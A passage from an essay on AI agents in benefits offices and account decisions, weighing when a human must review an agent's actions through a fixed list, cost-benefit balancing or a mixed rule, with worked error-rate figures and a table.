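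The company also has to count the customer's losses. If a wrong freeze costs the customer $2,000 but the company counts only the $100 it expects to lose when the customer leaves, the threshold for review rises to a 64 percent chance of error. The agent could then freeze an account without review even when it is probably wrong. The company should not count money it gains from a mistake either. As Marcus and colleagues argue about debt collection, a creditor has no legitimate interest in a judgment without the proof the law requires.

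A company doesn't have to use fair weights just because the test is a good one. Pasquale's worry about bargains applies here, since a company can write terms of service that let its software decide everything. Customers who need protection will have to get it from legislation or from promises that a court will enforce.

### A short fixed list

The table compares three ways to decide which of the benefits office's actions need prior review. Under the fixed rule, a person reviews every action that takes money away. Under the mixed rule, a person reviews every clawback, and the office uses the formula for everything else.

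| Proposed action | Fixed rule | Balancing | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about a form | Agent acts | Agent acts | Agent acts |
| Pause with a 1% chance of error | Person reviews | Agent acts | Agent acts |
| Pause with a 21% chance of error | Person reviews | Person reviews | Person reviews |
| Clawback with an estimated 0.5% chance of error | Person reviews | Agent acts | Person reviews |

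The mixed rule differs from balancing only for the clawback. If the agent is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, as estimated, reviewing 1,000 clawbacks prevents about $24,000 of harm at a cost of nearly $45,000, so the office loses about $21,000. If the agent is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the same reviews produce a net gain of about $51,000.

The fixed list protects people when they cannot trust an office to estimate its own error rate honestly. Michigan's agency collected penalties from the people it accused and had little reason to look for its own mistakes. An agency like that could easily persuade itself that its error rate was 0.5 percent, but it would find it harder to deny that seizing a tax refund was a clawback. Uncertainty alone does not justify the list, because an office that thought both error rates were possible could average them and put the result into the formula.

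Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests a similar division for a different problem, using AI to help govern AI. He would reserve some matters, such as rules for autonomous military AI, for people or for close human direction. On other matters, AI systems could do more of the work if they gave reasons and followed set procedures, with a person approving major changes.

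For a benefits office, the list of actions that always go to a person should contain those that do severe and lasting harm or depend on a judgment about someone's honesty. It should include finding intentional fraud, seizing a tax refund, garnishing wages and cutting off care that a disabled person needs every day. An ordinary pause in benefits can stay off the list if the recipient gets notice and a real chance to reply first. For actions on the list, the reviewer should read the file carefully and also give the recipient a chance to speak with them before the loss.

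The list has to stay short. After any well-publicized mistake, officials will want to add another type of action, and each addition takes reviewers' time from the cases already on the list. If the office added every pause, caseworkers would review the 800 low-risk pauses as well as the 200 doubtful ones, and might then read the fraud findings less carefully.
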